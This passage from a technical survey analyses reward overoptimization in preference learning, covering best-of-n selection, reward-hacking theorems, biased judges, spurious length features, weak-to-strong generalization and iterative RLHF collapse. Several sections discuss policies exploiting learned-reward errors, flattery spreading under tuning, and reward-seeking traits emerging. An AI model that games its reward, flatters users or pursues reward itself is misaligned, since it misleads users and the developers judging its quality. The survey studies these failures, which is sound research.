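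When T is large, the judge has little influence, and its effect on the error depends on a covariance, as in the tilting formula. Let a be the student's average answer minus the truth, and b the student's average minus the judge's favourite. Halder and Pehlevan's expansion implies that weak influence reduces the error if 2ab + s² is positive. Such influence increases the error only if the judge's favourite and the truth lie on opposite sides of the student's average and are far enough from it. Further terms of the expansion give the best n and T. The best T is low enough to use the judge's knowledge but high enough to avoid following its mistakes too closely.

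At a positive temperature T, the best judge usually differs from the teacher. The student's prior pulls its answers towards zero, and soft selection is too weak to correct this fully, so a judge that exaggerates the correction does better than one that is exactly right. The exaggeration needed grows with T. In a small simulation with ten features and 50 draws, the error was lowest close to the minimum given by the formula.

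Halder and Pehlevan also tested their theory's qualitative predictions on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small and now old model, wrote the answers, and Mistral-7B-Instruct judged them. With a simple judging prompt, accuracy peaked at a finite number of draws, n, and at an intermediate temperature. A detailed prompt improved the judge and lowered the best temperature, as their theory predicts, while the best number of draws stayed roughly the same. With a specialist judge that checks every step of the reasoning, the error fell as a power of n, but not as 1/n². A generalized theory allows other powers, 1/n^(2/(1+β)), where β depends on how the answers are distributed near the truth. Because β was fitted to the curve, the agreement is weak evidence for the theory.

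The model predicts that quality rises and then falls, a pattern nobody built into its curve directly. But Halder and Pehlevan set the distance between the judge's rule and the teacher by hand instead of deriving it from training on comparisons, so the model cannot be used to calculate how many comparisons would make a judge safe for a given n.

### How often the curve can turn

Khalaf and colleagues look for a result that does not depend on a particular model of the rewards. They replace each learned reward by its quantile u, which changes nothing for best-of-n because only the ranking matters. Let r(u) be the true reward of a response at quantile u. The average true reward after selection is the integral of r(u)·n·uⁿ⁻¹, and its slope in n is the average of

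r(u) · (1/n + ln u)

over the winners. The bracket is negative for low quantiles and positive for high ones, and it crosses zero once, at u = e^(−1/n). Raising n therefore moves probability from responses below this point to responses above it. The crossing is at the 90th percentile for n = 10 and at the 99th for n = 100. As n grows, the top few responses matter more and more.

Khalaf and colleagues conclude from this single crossing that the average true reward has at most one turning point, so it can only rise, only fall, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. They state this for best-of-n and a broader class of selection methods, and for any bounded, non-negative true reward.

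That is too broad, as a variant of the heavy-tailed example shows. In this variant, the flawed 1% of responses all receive the same overestimate, 10. The true reward of the selected response reaches about 1.54 with 25 draws. It drops to 0.83 with around 200, because the draws then usually include one or two flawed responses, and one of these is selected. With 1,000 draws, about ten responses are flawed. They all carry the same error, so the best of them is selected, and the true reward recovers to 1.50. It reaches 2.5 with 10,000 draws, so the curve has two turning points. Limiting the true reward to five standard deviations either way and adding a constant, so that the theorem's conditions hold, barely changes these numbers.

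For best-of-n, the conclusion does hold if r(u) itself has at most one turning point, because averaging over n·uⁿ⁻¹ cannot add any. This covers the caution example and probably many real cases. Despite its title, "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", the theorem doesn't establish that a decline will happen. It also allows a steady rise, as in the linear Gaussian model. The outcome depends on r(u), which the theorem takes as given.

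In their first experiment, Khalaf and colleagues had a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters write 60,000 responses to one summarization prompt, and scored them with a reward model. They set the true reward equal to this score, except among the top-scoring responses, where they made it fall as the score rose. The true reward from best-of-n therefore rose and then fell as n increased. When only the top 5% of responses were affected, soft selection with a well-chosen temperature gained about 10% more true reward than best-of-n once n reached about 50.

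The other experiment is a better test because nobody specified how the learned reward should fail. Khalaf and colleagues used a large reward model, AlpacaRM, as the teacher. They trained small reward models of 44 million parameters on 10,000 to 80,000 of its comparisons, in some cases with a quarter of the verdicts flipped, then used them to select among 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. In some runs the true reward rose to a single peak and then fell. Where the learned reward conflicted with the true one throughout, the reference policy itself was the best choice. The results fit the predicted shapes, though the theory did not predict which shape each run would have.

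The single peak makes the best n easy to find. HedgeTune, the paper's algorithm, finds the point where the slope is zero. For soft selection, this is where the covariance between the true reward and the learned quantile is zero. The algorithm requires true reward scores for a sample of responses, so a developer has to get some trustworthy judgements from elsewhere.

### The price of an imperfect reward under a KL penalty

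For the exponentially tilted policy, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, derive exact formulas that hold for any distribution of rewards, provided the averages in them are finite. The first concerns the reward that the policy optimizes. Taking logarithms of the tilt formula gives r/τ = ln(π_tilt/π_ref) + ln Z. Averaging this over the tuned policy, and subtracting its average over the reference policy, removes Z and leaves

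gain in reward = τ · [KL(π_tilt ‖ π_ref) + KL(π_ref ‖ π_tilt)].

For Gaussian rewards, the two divergences are equal, and the formula reduces to the square-root law of the linear model. The gain also equals a covariance under the reference policy, so one can estimate it from that policy's responses before any tuning.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues used such estimates to calculate the highest possible reward at each KL for a summarization task and a safety task. Best-of-n came very close to this limit, as it does in the Gaussian calculation, but needed almost 10,000 responses per prompt at the high end of the KL range. PPO, DPO and GRPO (group relative policy optimization, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that compares several responses to the same prompt) stayed well below the limit. A theory of the ideal tilted policy therefore describes best-of-n better than it describes the training methods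 developers mostly use.

Another formula gives the penalty for optimizing a learned reward instead of the true one. Let N be the error of the learned reward, learned minus true. Compare the policy tilted by the true reward with the policy tilted by the learned reward at the same τ. The shortfall in true reward simplifies to

shortfall = −Cov(r, e^(N/τ)) / average of e^(N/τ),

where r is the true reward, and both the covariance and the average run over the responses of the ideal policy. The shortfall is positive if the responses that the learned reward overestimates most tend to be bad ones. Dividing by a small τ magnifies the largest errors, as in the earlier example of one overrated response in a thousand.

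Monteiro Paes and colleagues conclude that the shortfall grows exponentially with the size of the error and with 1/τ. The formula supports this only in some cases, because the exponential also appears in the denominator. In the linear Gaussian model with weight vectors of length 1, the ideal policy gains 1/τ and the learned one gains R/τ, so the shortfall is (1 − R)/τ, which grows linearly in 1/τ. If the error is independent of the true reward, the shortfall is zero, because multiplying by e^(N/τ) then leaves the distribution of true rewards unchanged. Such errors increase the policy's KL divergence instead. If the true reward is bounded, the shortfall cannot exceed its range.

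The shortfall can even be negative. In the earlier logistic regression example with five comparisons per feature, the fitted weights were on average 1.5 times their true values, and the overlap was 0.85. At the same τ, tuning on that learned reward gains 50% more true reward than tuning on the true one, because the inflated weights move the policy further, but it also uses about 3.1 times as much KL. At equal KL, which is a fairer comparison, the learned reward delivers 85% of the ideal gain.

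The shortfall can also grow while the learned policy improves, because it is measured against an ideal policy that may be improving faster, as it does in the linear model. The formula gives the exact consequences of a given error N, but not the source of that error. Monteiro Paes and colleagues left reward hacking out of their experiments because others had already documented it, so the penalty formula has not yet been tested directly.

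The results also apply to a common remedy, averaging the scores of several reward models. If the models' errors are independent and average to zero, the gap between the policy's true reward and the ideal one shrinks as one over the square root of the number of models. If the models share a bias, averaging preserves it. The guarantee can be very loose. For rewards between −5 and 5 and τ = 1, the worst-case constant that converts error in the reward into lost true reward is e¹⁰, or about 22,000.

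### Learning from success and failure

Best-of-n and the ideal tilt leave out the training process. *The RL Perceptron* (Patel, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes a policy as it learns. The student makes T yes-or-no decisions in a row, each about a fresh vector of D Gaussian features, and the teacher's weights determine which decisions are right. The student's only feedback, given at the end of the episode, is whether it succeeded, which in the basic version means getting all T decisions right. After a success it strengthens the decisions it made, with step size a, and after a failure it weakens them, with step size b.

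When D is large, random fluctuations average out. If the student's weight vector has a fixed length, the equations of Patel and colleagues reduce to one for the overlap R:

dR/dα = (a + b)/√(2π) · (1 − R²) · P^(T−1) − (R/2T) · [a²P^T + b²(1 − P^T)].

Here α is the number of episodes divided by D, and P = 1 − arccos(R)/π is the chance that one decision is right. The first term is the signal and the second is the noise that each update adds. At the start P is one half, so with T = 13 the factor P^(T−1) is 1/4,096 and learning is very slow. Once R has grown a little, successes become more frequent and learning accelerates. This produces a long plateau followed by a rapid rise, which an ordinary perceptron with a label for every decision doesn't show.

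Penalizing failure adds to the signal, but it also adds noise in nearly every early episode. Solving the equation for T = 13 and a = 1 shows that this creates three phases. When b is below about 0.25, R climbs to a single good value, but learning slows greatly just below that threshold, which can cancel the early benefit of a penalty. Between about 0.25 and 0.74, in a phase Patel and colleagues call "hybrid-hard", R has two stable values. At b = 0.5, for example, the student can settle at an overlap of 0.95, or at 0.017, where it is wrong 49.5% of the time. A student that starts with random weights almost always gets stuck at the low value. In their simulations with 900 features, random fluctuations occasionally let a student escape to the good value. Above 0.74, only a bad value remains.

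The model has a phase transition but no overoptimization. The success criterion comes from the teacher, so there is no learned reward to overoptimize. With constant step sizes and a fixed length, R also cannot rise and then fall, because the equation allows only one direction of change at each value of R.

A lenient success criterion is the model's closest equivalent to a flawed reward. If, say, ten right decisions out of 13 count as a success, successes come early and the student learns quickly. But each success may also reinforce up to three wrong decisions, and the final overlap is lower than under a strict criterion, which slows learning at first. Patel and colleagues found the same trade-off in a modified version of Bossfight, a video game in which the agent dodges projectiles. Agents trained with four lives improved faster, but agents trained with one life eventually did better when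 tested with one life. A deeper network playing Pong showed a similar pattern. These experiments support the prediction about leniency but do not test for the phases created by penalties.

### Which traits spread

Reinforcement learning can also change traits of a policy that nobody rewarded. To describe these changes, we can replace the true reward in the covariance formula with any measurable trait, such as flattery or answer length. As 1/τ rises, the trait's average level changes at a rate equal to its covariance with the learned reward. The corresponding result for natural selection is the Price equation.

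Suppose 1% of a reference policy's responses flatter the user, and their learned rewards have the same bell-shaped spread as those of the other responses but are 1 higher on average. Tilting multiplies the odds of flattery by e^(1/τ), which raises its share of responses to 2.7% at τ = 1 and 60% at τ = 0.2. This can happen even if flattery itself has no effect on the reward model's score, as long as flattering responses tend to have something else that the model scores highly.

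*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows that training can make a trait more or less common even when the trait doesn't affect the reward. It uses a small policy, stored as a table of probabilities and trained with GRPO, and a hidden quality determines the reward. Traits positively correlated with quality became more common, and negatively correlated traits became rarer. A trait that no response displays cannot spread, however strongly the reward would favour it.

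The Price equation can't predict by itself when the true reward will start to fall. If the true reward is the trait of interest, the equation gives the next small change in its average from its current covariance with the learned reward, and shows a decline once that covariance is negative. But the covariance changes as training moves the policy, so predicting when it will turn negative also requires a model of which responses the policy will produce later and how the learned reward will score them.

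Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, aims to measure the pressures that make a trait more or less common during training. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, is meant to make arguments about misaligned traits quantitative, and the researchers checked it on several training set-ups. One trait of concern is reward-seeking, which means reasoning about reward itself rather than behaving in ways that happen to earn it. In a separate toy model, *Physics of RL*, more varied training tasks make reward-seeking more likely to emerge, and enough variety makes it dominant even if it starts out rare. The boundary between where it becomes dominant and where it doesn't is roughly a straight line when initial rarity and task variety are both on logarithmic scales. A policy that works out what is being rewarded can gain on every task, while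 a trick that suits one task gains only when that task comes up. Such a policy need not score worse on the true reward during training. Whether it does later depends on where the learned and true rewards differ, and neither framework derives those differences from comparisons.

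## Learning from a biased teacher

A noisy teacher's mistakes cancel out over many comparisons, but a biased teacher makes the same mistake every time, so the student learns it too. For example, a judge might value caution, as people do, but also consistently reward length.

### The error that more comparisons cannot remove

Let the true weights t and a second direction b both have length 1 and be at right angles. The judge compares responses by t + μb, where μ is the size of the bias. With unlimited comparisons, the student finds the judge's direction exactly. Its overlap with the true weights is then

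R = 1/√(1 + μ²),

and its generalization error, measured against the true values, is arctan(μ)/π. That is 6.3% at μ = 0.2, 14.8% at μ = 0.5 and 25% at μ = 1.

With fewer comparisons, the student also makes sampling errors. For Hebb's rule these point in random directions, so its overlap with the true weights is its overlap with the judge multiplied by the R above. For a noiseless judge with μ = 0.5 this gives:

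| Comparisons per feature | Disagreement with the judge | Error against the true values |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 29% | 31% |
| 10 | 12% | 19% |
| 100 | 4% | 15.2% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 14.8% |

A developer who tests the student on fresh verdicts from the same judge sees only the middle column.

In Hebb's formula, sampling error has the same effect as a bias of size 1/(m√α). So 6.3 comparisons per feature from an unbiased noiseless judge are as good as unlimited comparisons from this biased one. An unbiased Bradley-Terry judge at unit signal strength needs about 23 per feature, or 96,000 comparisons for 4,096 features.

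Developers often have many verdicts from an AI judge and only a few from people. They can cancel the AI judge's bias by measuring it on the pairs that people have also judged, but with few such pairs the measurement is noisy. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, apply only a fraction a of this correction to each training gradient. If B is the bias in the gradient and AI verdicts are unlimited, the best fraction is

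a = B²/(B² + S/n),

where n is the number of human verdicts in the batch and S is the part of the human gradients' variance that the AI gradients cannot predict. When B² equals S/n, half the correction is best, and it gives half the squared error of the full correction. As n grows, a approaches 1. In their experiments with fixed mixtures, the best choice for an accurate judge was to rely almost entirely on its labels, and for a biased judge it was an intermediate mixture.

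### Features that merely accompany quality

A student can also become biased even when the judge is unbiased. If good answers tend to be longer or more agreeable, the student can learn to reward those features instead of quality. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-Based Reward Learning* lists verbosity, agreeable tone and sycophancy among the features reward models exploit.

In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) analyse this for DPO with a log-linear policy, which amounts to logistic regression on feature differences. They separate causal features, which determine a response's value, from spurious ones. They assume that predicted reward gaps are small enough that the logistic curve is nearly straight.

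With one feature of each type, say quality and length, the solution is short. Scale both differences to a mean square of 1 and let ρ be their correlation. Suppose that winners exceed losers on average by q in quality and by l in length. With unlimited comparisons, DPO's implicit reward gives length the weight

2(l − ρq)/(1 − ρ²).

The paper calls the term l mean bias. Winners tend to be longer, so length predicts the verdict. The term ρq is leakage, in which weight that belongs to quality moves to length because the two are correlated. Moya and colleagues conclude that if l or ρ is nonzero, length "generically" gets some weight, and more data from the same source will not remove it.

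"Generically" leaves out an important case. If the judge considers only quality, and length is ρ times quality plus unrelated noise, then l = ρq and the two terms cancel. With a Bradley-Terry judge, the full logistic fit also gives length no weight. Length therefore gets weight only if it helps predict the verdict beyond what the quality features predict, perhaps because the judge slightly favours length or because the quality features are incomplete. Correlation with quality alone is not enough. A companion post, *tie training can make dpo rlhf trained ais generalize better*, claims too broadly that spurious weights remain even when the preferences match true value perfectly.

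A finite training run can still leave a lot of weight on length. If ρ = 0.99 and the judge considers only quality, the correct weights are 1 for quality and 0 for length. Gradient descent learns the sum of the two weights 199 times faster than the difference between them. When it has learned 99% of the sum, it has learned only 2% of the difference, and the weights are 0.51 for quality and 0.48 for length. The student then orders 98% of pairs correctly under the training correlation, 76% if the correlation disappears and 62% if it reverses.

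The test on a language model gave figures similar to those from the two-feature calculation. Moya and colleagues used DPO to train Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model, to choose between hotels. Price, distance and rating helped determine a hotel's value, while features such as building age and lobby size had a correlation of 0.99 with value in the training data. The model chose correctly 92% of the time under the training correlation, 74% when the researchers removed it and 64% when they reversed it. The match is partly luck, because the stopping point in the calculation was arbitrary and the hotels had more features. But it means that slow learning could explain these results without any bias that would remain even with unlimited data.

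A test on a smaller neural network is better evidence for a lasting bias. The network's accuracy when the correlations were reversed stayed at about 25% as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs.

### Training on ties

As a remedy, Moya and colleagues propose adding ties, pairs of responses with equal value but different spurious features, and picking the winner of each at random. Suppose the model scores the longer response in a tied pair 2 higher. Its loss is 0.13 if the longer response wins and 2.13 if the shorter one wins, an average of 1.13. If the scores were equal, the loss would be 0.69 either way, so training shrinks the gap between them. Because the two responses have the same causal features, training can shrink the gap only by reducing the spurious weights.

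If ties make up a share p of the data, and spurious features vary v times as much in ties as in ordinary pairs, the spurious weights shrink to at most

(1 − p)/(1 − p + pv)

of their former size, under simplifying assumptions about the variances. With v = 5, a 10% share of ties cuts them to 64% and a 30% share to 32%. Simulations with linear models matched this formula.

For the hotel model, adding 30% ties with strong spurious contrasts left accuracy at 92% under the training correlation and raised it to 83% with the correlation removed and 87% with it reversed. Ties with little spurious contrast gave 91%, 82% and 77% in the same three conditions. The smaller network's accuracy under reversed correlations rose from about 25% to 70% when a quarter of its data were ties.

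The hotel model did better with the correlation reversed than with it removed, which is odd because shrinking positive weights towards zero should give the opposite order. Perhaps the remaining spurious weights had mixed signs. Such weights would largely cancel while the spurious features rise and fall together, but would add noise once the features vary independently.

A tie has no effect if the model is already indifferent between the two options. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) therefore choose the ties with the largest reward gaps under the DPO-tuned model. They prove that when the spurious differences are Gaussian and the ties' total weight is small, this choice reduces spurious reliance in expectation at least as much as any other selection based on the gaps alone. In their experiments, the selected ties reduced spurious reliance about as much as a larger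 random set did.

Training on ties cannot correct the bias of the judge who labels them. If the judge with μ = 0.5 also decides which pairs are tied, those pairs differ only at right angles to t + μb. Training on them pushes the student towards the judge's direction, and the 14.8% error remains. A more careful judge with μ = 0.2 could lower it to 6.3%. The companion post likewise describes the method as a remedy for wrong generalization from correct preferences, not for wrong preferences.

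### Copying a teacher that lacks a feature

In distillation, a student model learns to reproduce the numerical outputs of a teacher model, which may be unable to represent part of the truth. *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification* (Hara and Hino, 2026) studies this case with three small two-layer networks: the true network, the teacher and the student. Every hidden unit of the true network responds to a factor of strength δ that the teacher lacks. When the inputs are high-dimensional and Gaussian, equations for a few overlaps describe the student's training.

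They prove that the student's imitation error follows exactly the same path whatever the value of δ, while its error against the truth rises with δ. The first result follows from the set-up, since the teacher's outputs contain no trace of the missing factor. The error against the truth also rises roughly in proportion to the number of hidden units in the true network. With 12 units and δ = 0.15, it exceeded the imitation error by about 0.27, although large students reduced the imitation error to about 0.09.

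An identity connects the errors, each defined as half a mean square:

true error − imitation error = teacher's error + average of (truth − teacher)(teacher − student).

When the student imitates the teacher perfectly, the last term is zero and the student has all of the teacher's error, so it can do better than the teacher only by differing from it.

### When a student can beat its teacher

Rearranging the identity gives the exact condition. The student's error is lower than the teacher's if and only if

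average of (teacher − truth)(teacher − student) > ½ · average of (teacher − student)².

To outperform its teacher, the student has to differ from it in ways that correct the teacher's mistakes. Researchers call it weak-to-strong generalization when a student outperforms a weaker teacher. Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI observed this in some cases when they fine-tuned GPT-4 on labels from a fine-tuned GPT-2.

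Regularization is one reason a student might improve on its teacher. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) solves the case in which both use ridge regression on Gaussian features of equal variance, in the proportional limit. The teacher's best penalty equals the noise variance times the number of features per example. If the teacher's penalty is at least this large, no student beats it. If it is smaller, the teacher has fitted too much noise, and a student with more examples than features beats the teacher with any sufficiently small positive penalty. A student with fewer examples than features does so only if a further condition holds and its penalty lies within a limited range.

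Suppose a teacher fits two examples per feature without a penalty, and the noise is as large as the signal. The squared error of its weights then equals the squared length of the true weights, which is 1. A student with unlimited examples and a suitable penalty halves each of the teacher's weights, which reduces the error to 0.5.

This gain has limited use for values learned from comparisons, because halving every weight doesn't change how responses are ranked. When all features have equal variance, the student's weights point in the same direction as the teacher's, apart from random errors due to the student's own sample, so the student can estimate the size of reward gaps better than its teacher but cannot rank responses better.

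The student can improve the ranking only by treating some directions differently from others. Moniri and Hassani show that a student whose penalty suits the task can beat even an optimally tuned teacher. In the case with μ = 0.5, a penalty that halves the weight along b and leaves the weight along t unchanged reduces the error from 14.8% to 7.8%. Ties certified by a better judge work in the same way. Moniri and Hassani also show that a nonlinear student can learn an easy feature from its teacher while keeping a hard one from pretraining.

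Early stopping can also separate the truth from the teacher's mistakes. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) analyzes a teacher and a student that both have a random, fixed first layer. The teacher fits the truth as well as its limited width allows, and an infinitely wide student trains on the teacher's outputs. If the truth is scaled to a mean square of 1 and the teacher's mean squared error is L, then by the geometry of least squares, the teacher's output is (1 − L) times the truth plus an unrelated part with mean square L(1 − L). If early stopping makes the student drop the unrelated part, the student's error is only L², so a 10% error becomes 1%. The student's output is then the truth scaled by 1 − L, which keeps everything in the correct order.

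The student can drop most of that part because it learns simple patterns before complicated ones, and the unrelated part lies mostly in patterns more complicated than the truth. If training continues indefinitely, the student reproduces the teacher exactly. Oliveira and Paquette prove that L² is the best possible result and that stopping training at the right time achieves it, up to a constant factor, when the truth has a single level of complexity and the teacher is wide enough to learn it. When the truth mixes several levels, each may need a different stopping time, and the gain can be smaller. Their theorems are about formulas for large networks. Oliveira and Paquette assume that real random-feature networks follow these formulas, and their simulations closely match them.

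So the student outperforms the teacher when the teacher's mistakes lie in directions that the student learns slowly or penalizes heavily. A judge's bias toward longer answers is probably not such a mistake, because length is among the easiest features to learn.

Mistakes that change over time can also average out. In *Statistical Mechanics of On-line Learning*, Urakami, Miyoshi and Okada consider a perceptron teacher that keeps learning from a truth it cannot represent, so its weights circle the true ones at a fixed distance. A student that learns slowly from this teacher has a lower error than the teacher for a while, but eventually their errors are the same. In *On-line Learning of an Unlearnable True Teacher through Mobile Ensemble Teachers*, Hirama and Hukushima (2008) find that a student using Hebb's rule eventually points in the true direction, even with only one teacher, as long as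 the teacher keeps moving. If that teacher stops, the student ends up pointing in the teacher's direction.

### When the policy shapes the reward model's data

Developers often tune a policy in rounds. After each round, judges compare the policy's new responses, and the reward model trains on the results. This can repair a flawed reward. In the earlier example, the true reward peaks at moderate caution. If a linear reward is refitted to the policy's current responses, its slope falls to zero when their average caution reaches the peak, so the policy stops there.

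But the policy also determines which comparisons the reward model learns from. Suppose the true reward of an answer is its substance, s, and its length, l, is irrelevant. Judges compare the policy's responses, all close to one point (s, l), with a reference response at (0, 0), and their win rates reveal the advantage s. A linear reward model with a very light penalty fits this advantage with the smallest weights possible,

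s · (s, l)/(s² + l²).

The weights (0.5, 0.5) reward substance s and length l equally, so the policy increases both by the same amount, and the next reward model still cannot separate their effects. If the penalty for leaving the reference is (s² + l²)/4, the policy settles at (s, l) = (1, 1), although the best point is (2, 0). More varied responses would prevent this by showing that length alone adds no value.

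*Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) treats such rounds as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader (here, the policy) moves first, taking into account how a follower (the reward model) will respond. In the example, the retrained reward model always gives the policy's response its true reward, s. A policy trained to account for this retraining would therefore follow the gradient of s, which is (1, 0), before the cost. Standard training treats the reward model as fixed and follows (0.5, 0.5). The difference, (0.5, −0.5), is the steering term.

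In general, a policy with foresight maximizes

r(x, y) + g · I(x, y).

Here I(x, y) describes how adding the response to the training data would shift the reward model's weights, and g is the direction in which shifting those weights raises the policy's average reward. The added term tends to lower the value of overrated responses and raise that of underrated ones. Standard methods omit this term, and Gauthier and colleagues call the resulting failure "alignment collapse", in which the policy exploits the reward model's errors and retraining on the policy's responses reinforces those errors.

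Their remedy, foresighted policy optimization, adds an approximate steering term to the objective. For a reward model trained on scores, this term subtracts the overestimate of a response's reward, multiplied by the squared length of the reward's gradient with respect to the model's weights. Because the overestimate is unknown in practice, a second version estimates it from the change in a response's score between two successive reward models, where a falling score suggests that the response was overrated.

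In a ten-dimensional simulation with a neural reward model, the standard policy approached the true optimum and then drifted away. The foresighted policy, which had access to the true reward, converged to the optimum. The standard policy was most likely to fail when the reward model was too small to represent the true reward.

Gauthier and colleagues also tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct over 500 iterations, using another language model in place of the human judge. They compared the resulting models on 817 questions from TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. Excluding ties, the version that uses successive reward models to estimate the size of the overestimate beat standard training in 55% of cases (242 to 201). The version that consults the judge directly won 63%, but it used the judge's preferences when selecting responses, which standard training did not. These comparisons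 show an advantage for foresight, but they don't show that standard training had collapsed.

The theory also requires the reward model's training loss to have a single minimum, which is not true of large neural networks, and it assumes the judge's verdicts are correct. If the judge is biased, a policy with perfect foresight would maximize the biased reward.

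## The case for guarantees that assume no data distribution

The exact results so far depend on a known distribution of prompts and responses, usually a Gaussian one. Nobody knows the real distribution, because users change what they ask, developers mix comparisons from several sources, and tuning changes the responses a policy produces. Researchers in the rival tradition therefore try to prove guarantees that hold for every distribution, and to find the measurable properties of a dataset that make those guarantees strong or weak.

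A low average error can also hide failures in the cases that matter most. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) gives the example of two driving networks that learn to imitate people. One predicts ordinary trajectories on wide roads slightly better but is far worse at avoiding rare hazards. It has the lower average loss because wide roads are common, although the other network is the safer driver. Generalization error has the same weakness because it averages over typical comparisons.

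Most guarantees for preference learning still assume the Bradley-Terry model and a reward that is linear in known features.

### Coverage

Suppose a reward depends on two features, caution and length, and a developer has 10,000 comparisons. In 9,900 of them, the responses differ by one unit of caution and have the same length. In the other 100, they differ by one unit of length and are equally cautious. When verdicts are close to even, each comparison adds about 0.25 to the Fisher information for the weight of the feature that differs. The standard error of the fitted weight is then about 1/√(0.25 × 9,900) = 0.02 for caution and 1/√(0.25 × 100) = 0.2 for length.

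A test on fresh comparisons from the same source would barely reveal the larger error, since only one in a hundred involves length. But if the tuned policy writes answers that are five units longer, their learned reward is off by about 1, enough to predict a 73% chance of winning when the true chance is 50%.

Theorists say that the data cover caution well and length poorly. To measure this, let Σ be the average of xxᵀ over the dataset, where x is the feature difference in a comparison. The uncertainty about the reward gap for a new difference u is then roughly proportional to

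√(u·Σ⁻¹u / n).

The quantity u·Σ⁻¹u is 1.01 for one unit of caution, 100 for one unit of length, and infinite for a direction in which no compared pair differs. If the features are frozen, a developer can calculate it for any pair of responses without knowing what distribution the data came from.

### When a good estimate gives a bad policy

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove that maximum likelihood estimates the reward accurately on the kinds of pairs that people compared. If e is the error in the fitted weights and Σ is invertible, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

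√(e·Σe) ≤ (C/γ) · √((d + log(1/δ))/n).

The left-hand side is the root mean square error in the reward gaps of the compared pairs. C is a universal constant, and γ is the slope of the logistic function at a gap of LB, where L bounds the length of a response's feature vector and B bounds the length of the weight vector.

This accuracy does not guarantee a good policy. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four responses in which the policy that always picks the highest learned reward loses at least 0.1 in expected true reward, however many comparisons there are. In a simpler example, responses A, B and C have true rewards of 1, 0 and −1. Judges compare A with B n − 1 times, and C with B once. C has a 27% chance of winning its only comparison. If it wins, maximum likelihood raises its reward as far as the limit on the weights allows, so the policy picks C and loses 2. The expected loss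 is therefore at least 0.54 however large n is. The mean square error on compared pairs still becomes small, because C appears in only one of the n comparisons.

The remedy, called pessimism, is to judge each policy by a cautious estimate of its reward. Zhu and colleagues subtract a penalty proportional to √(u·Σ⁻¹u), where u is the policy's average feature vector minus a fixed reference vector. In the example, C gets a large penalty and the policy picks A. In the caution and length example, suppose the fitted weights are 0.20 for caution and 0.30 for length, and the policy can add five units of either feature. The learned rewards are then 1.0 for caution and 1.5 for length. Subtracting two standard errors leaves 0.8 and −0.5, so a pessimistic policy chooses caution.

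The reference vector matters because comparisons depend only on differences between responses. If a feature equals 1 in every response, comparisons can't determine its weight, but that weight doesn't affect any choice. Without a reference vector, the penalty could be enormous even for a policy that the data cover well.

Pessimism works when the penalties are large enough to cover the estimation errors, because no policy's cautious estimate then exceeds its true reward. The chosen policy has the highest cautious estimate, so its true reward is at least the cautious estimate for the best policy. That estimate falls short of the best policy's true reward by at most twice the best policy's penalty. The loss therefore depends only on how well the data cover the best policy, and poor coverage of bad policies does no harm. Zhu and colleagues also prove that, up to a constant factor, no method has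 a better worst case.

The loss can fall faster with a KL penalty. *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (2026) describes upper and lower bounds for pessimistic learning of order 1/n, multiplied by factors that depend on coverage. The rate is 1/n because the penalized objective is flat at its maximum, so a small reward error ε adds only about ε²/(2τ) to the loss, and ε² falls as 1/n.

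### Pessimism without a reward model

The penalty is hard to compute when the whole network is trainable. Zhu and colleagues regard the usual KL penalty as a practical substitute, since it keeps the policy close to responses the reference policy is likely to produce. But the responses in the dataset often come from other models, so the reference policy may be unlikely to produce them.

Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, use disagreement between models instead. Their method, PEPO, splits the comparisons into separate parts and tunes one DPO-style policy on each. It then scores every response by the lowest probability any policy gives it, after correcting for scale, so a response becomes likely only if none of the policies gives it a low probability.

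Their guarantee depends on how well the data cover the best policy, while the usual guarantee for DPO depends on how well they cover every policy. For a policy that always gives the same answer to a prompt, the coverage coefficient is one divided by that answer's share of the data. If the best answer makes up 20% of the data and the rarest makes up 0.1%, the coefficient is 5 for the policy that always gives the best answer and 1,000 for the one that always gives the rarest.

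However, PEPO's guarantee also contains the square of the number of possible responses. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 possible answers of 100 tokens, so the bound is too loose to be useful for a language model. The experiments are more informative. In models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, DPO's win rate against the initial model rose for a few epochs and then dropped, while PEPO's rose and levelled off when the ensemble had at least two or three policies.

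Collecting fresh comparisons is another way to improve coverage. In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026), Kim, Yun and colleagues study DPO in rounds, with judges comparing responses from the latest policy. A large enough first batch moves the policy towards its target. The new policy's responses then cover the target better, so the next batch is more informative. According to their theorem, the number of comparisons needed to reach error ε grows with the logarithm of 1/ε. A learner that keeps sampling from the original policy needs a number proportional to 1/ε² in the worst case.

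The logarithmic rate can't continue to arbitrarily small errors, though, because Bradley-Terry noise eventually limits the rate to 1/√n, however the pairs are chosen. Fresh sampling can remove the error due to poor coverage, which may be very large, but not the error due to noisy comparisons.

### Stability of policy optimization

Guarantees for reward learning usually treat policy optimization as a solved step. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026) studies that step through algorithmic stability, which measures how much replacing one training prompt changes the outcome. If the change is small for every prompt, the procedure cannot have overfitted much.

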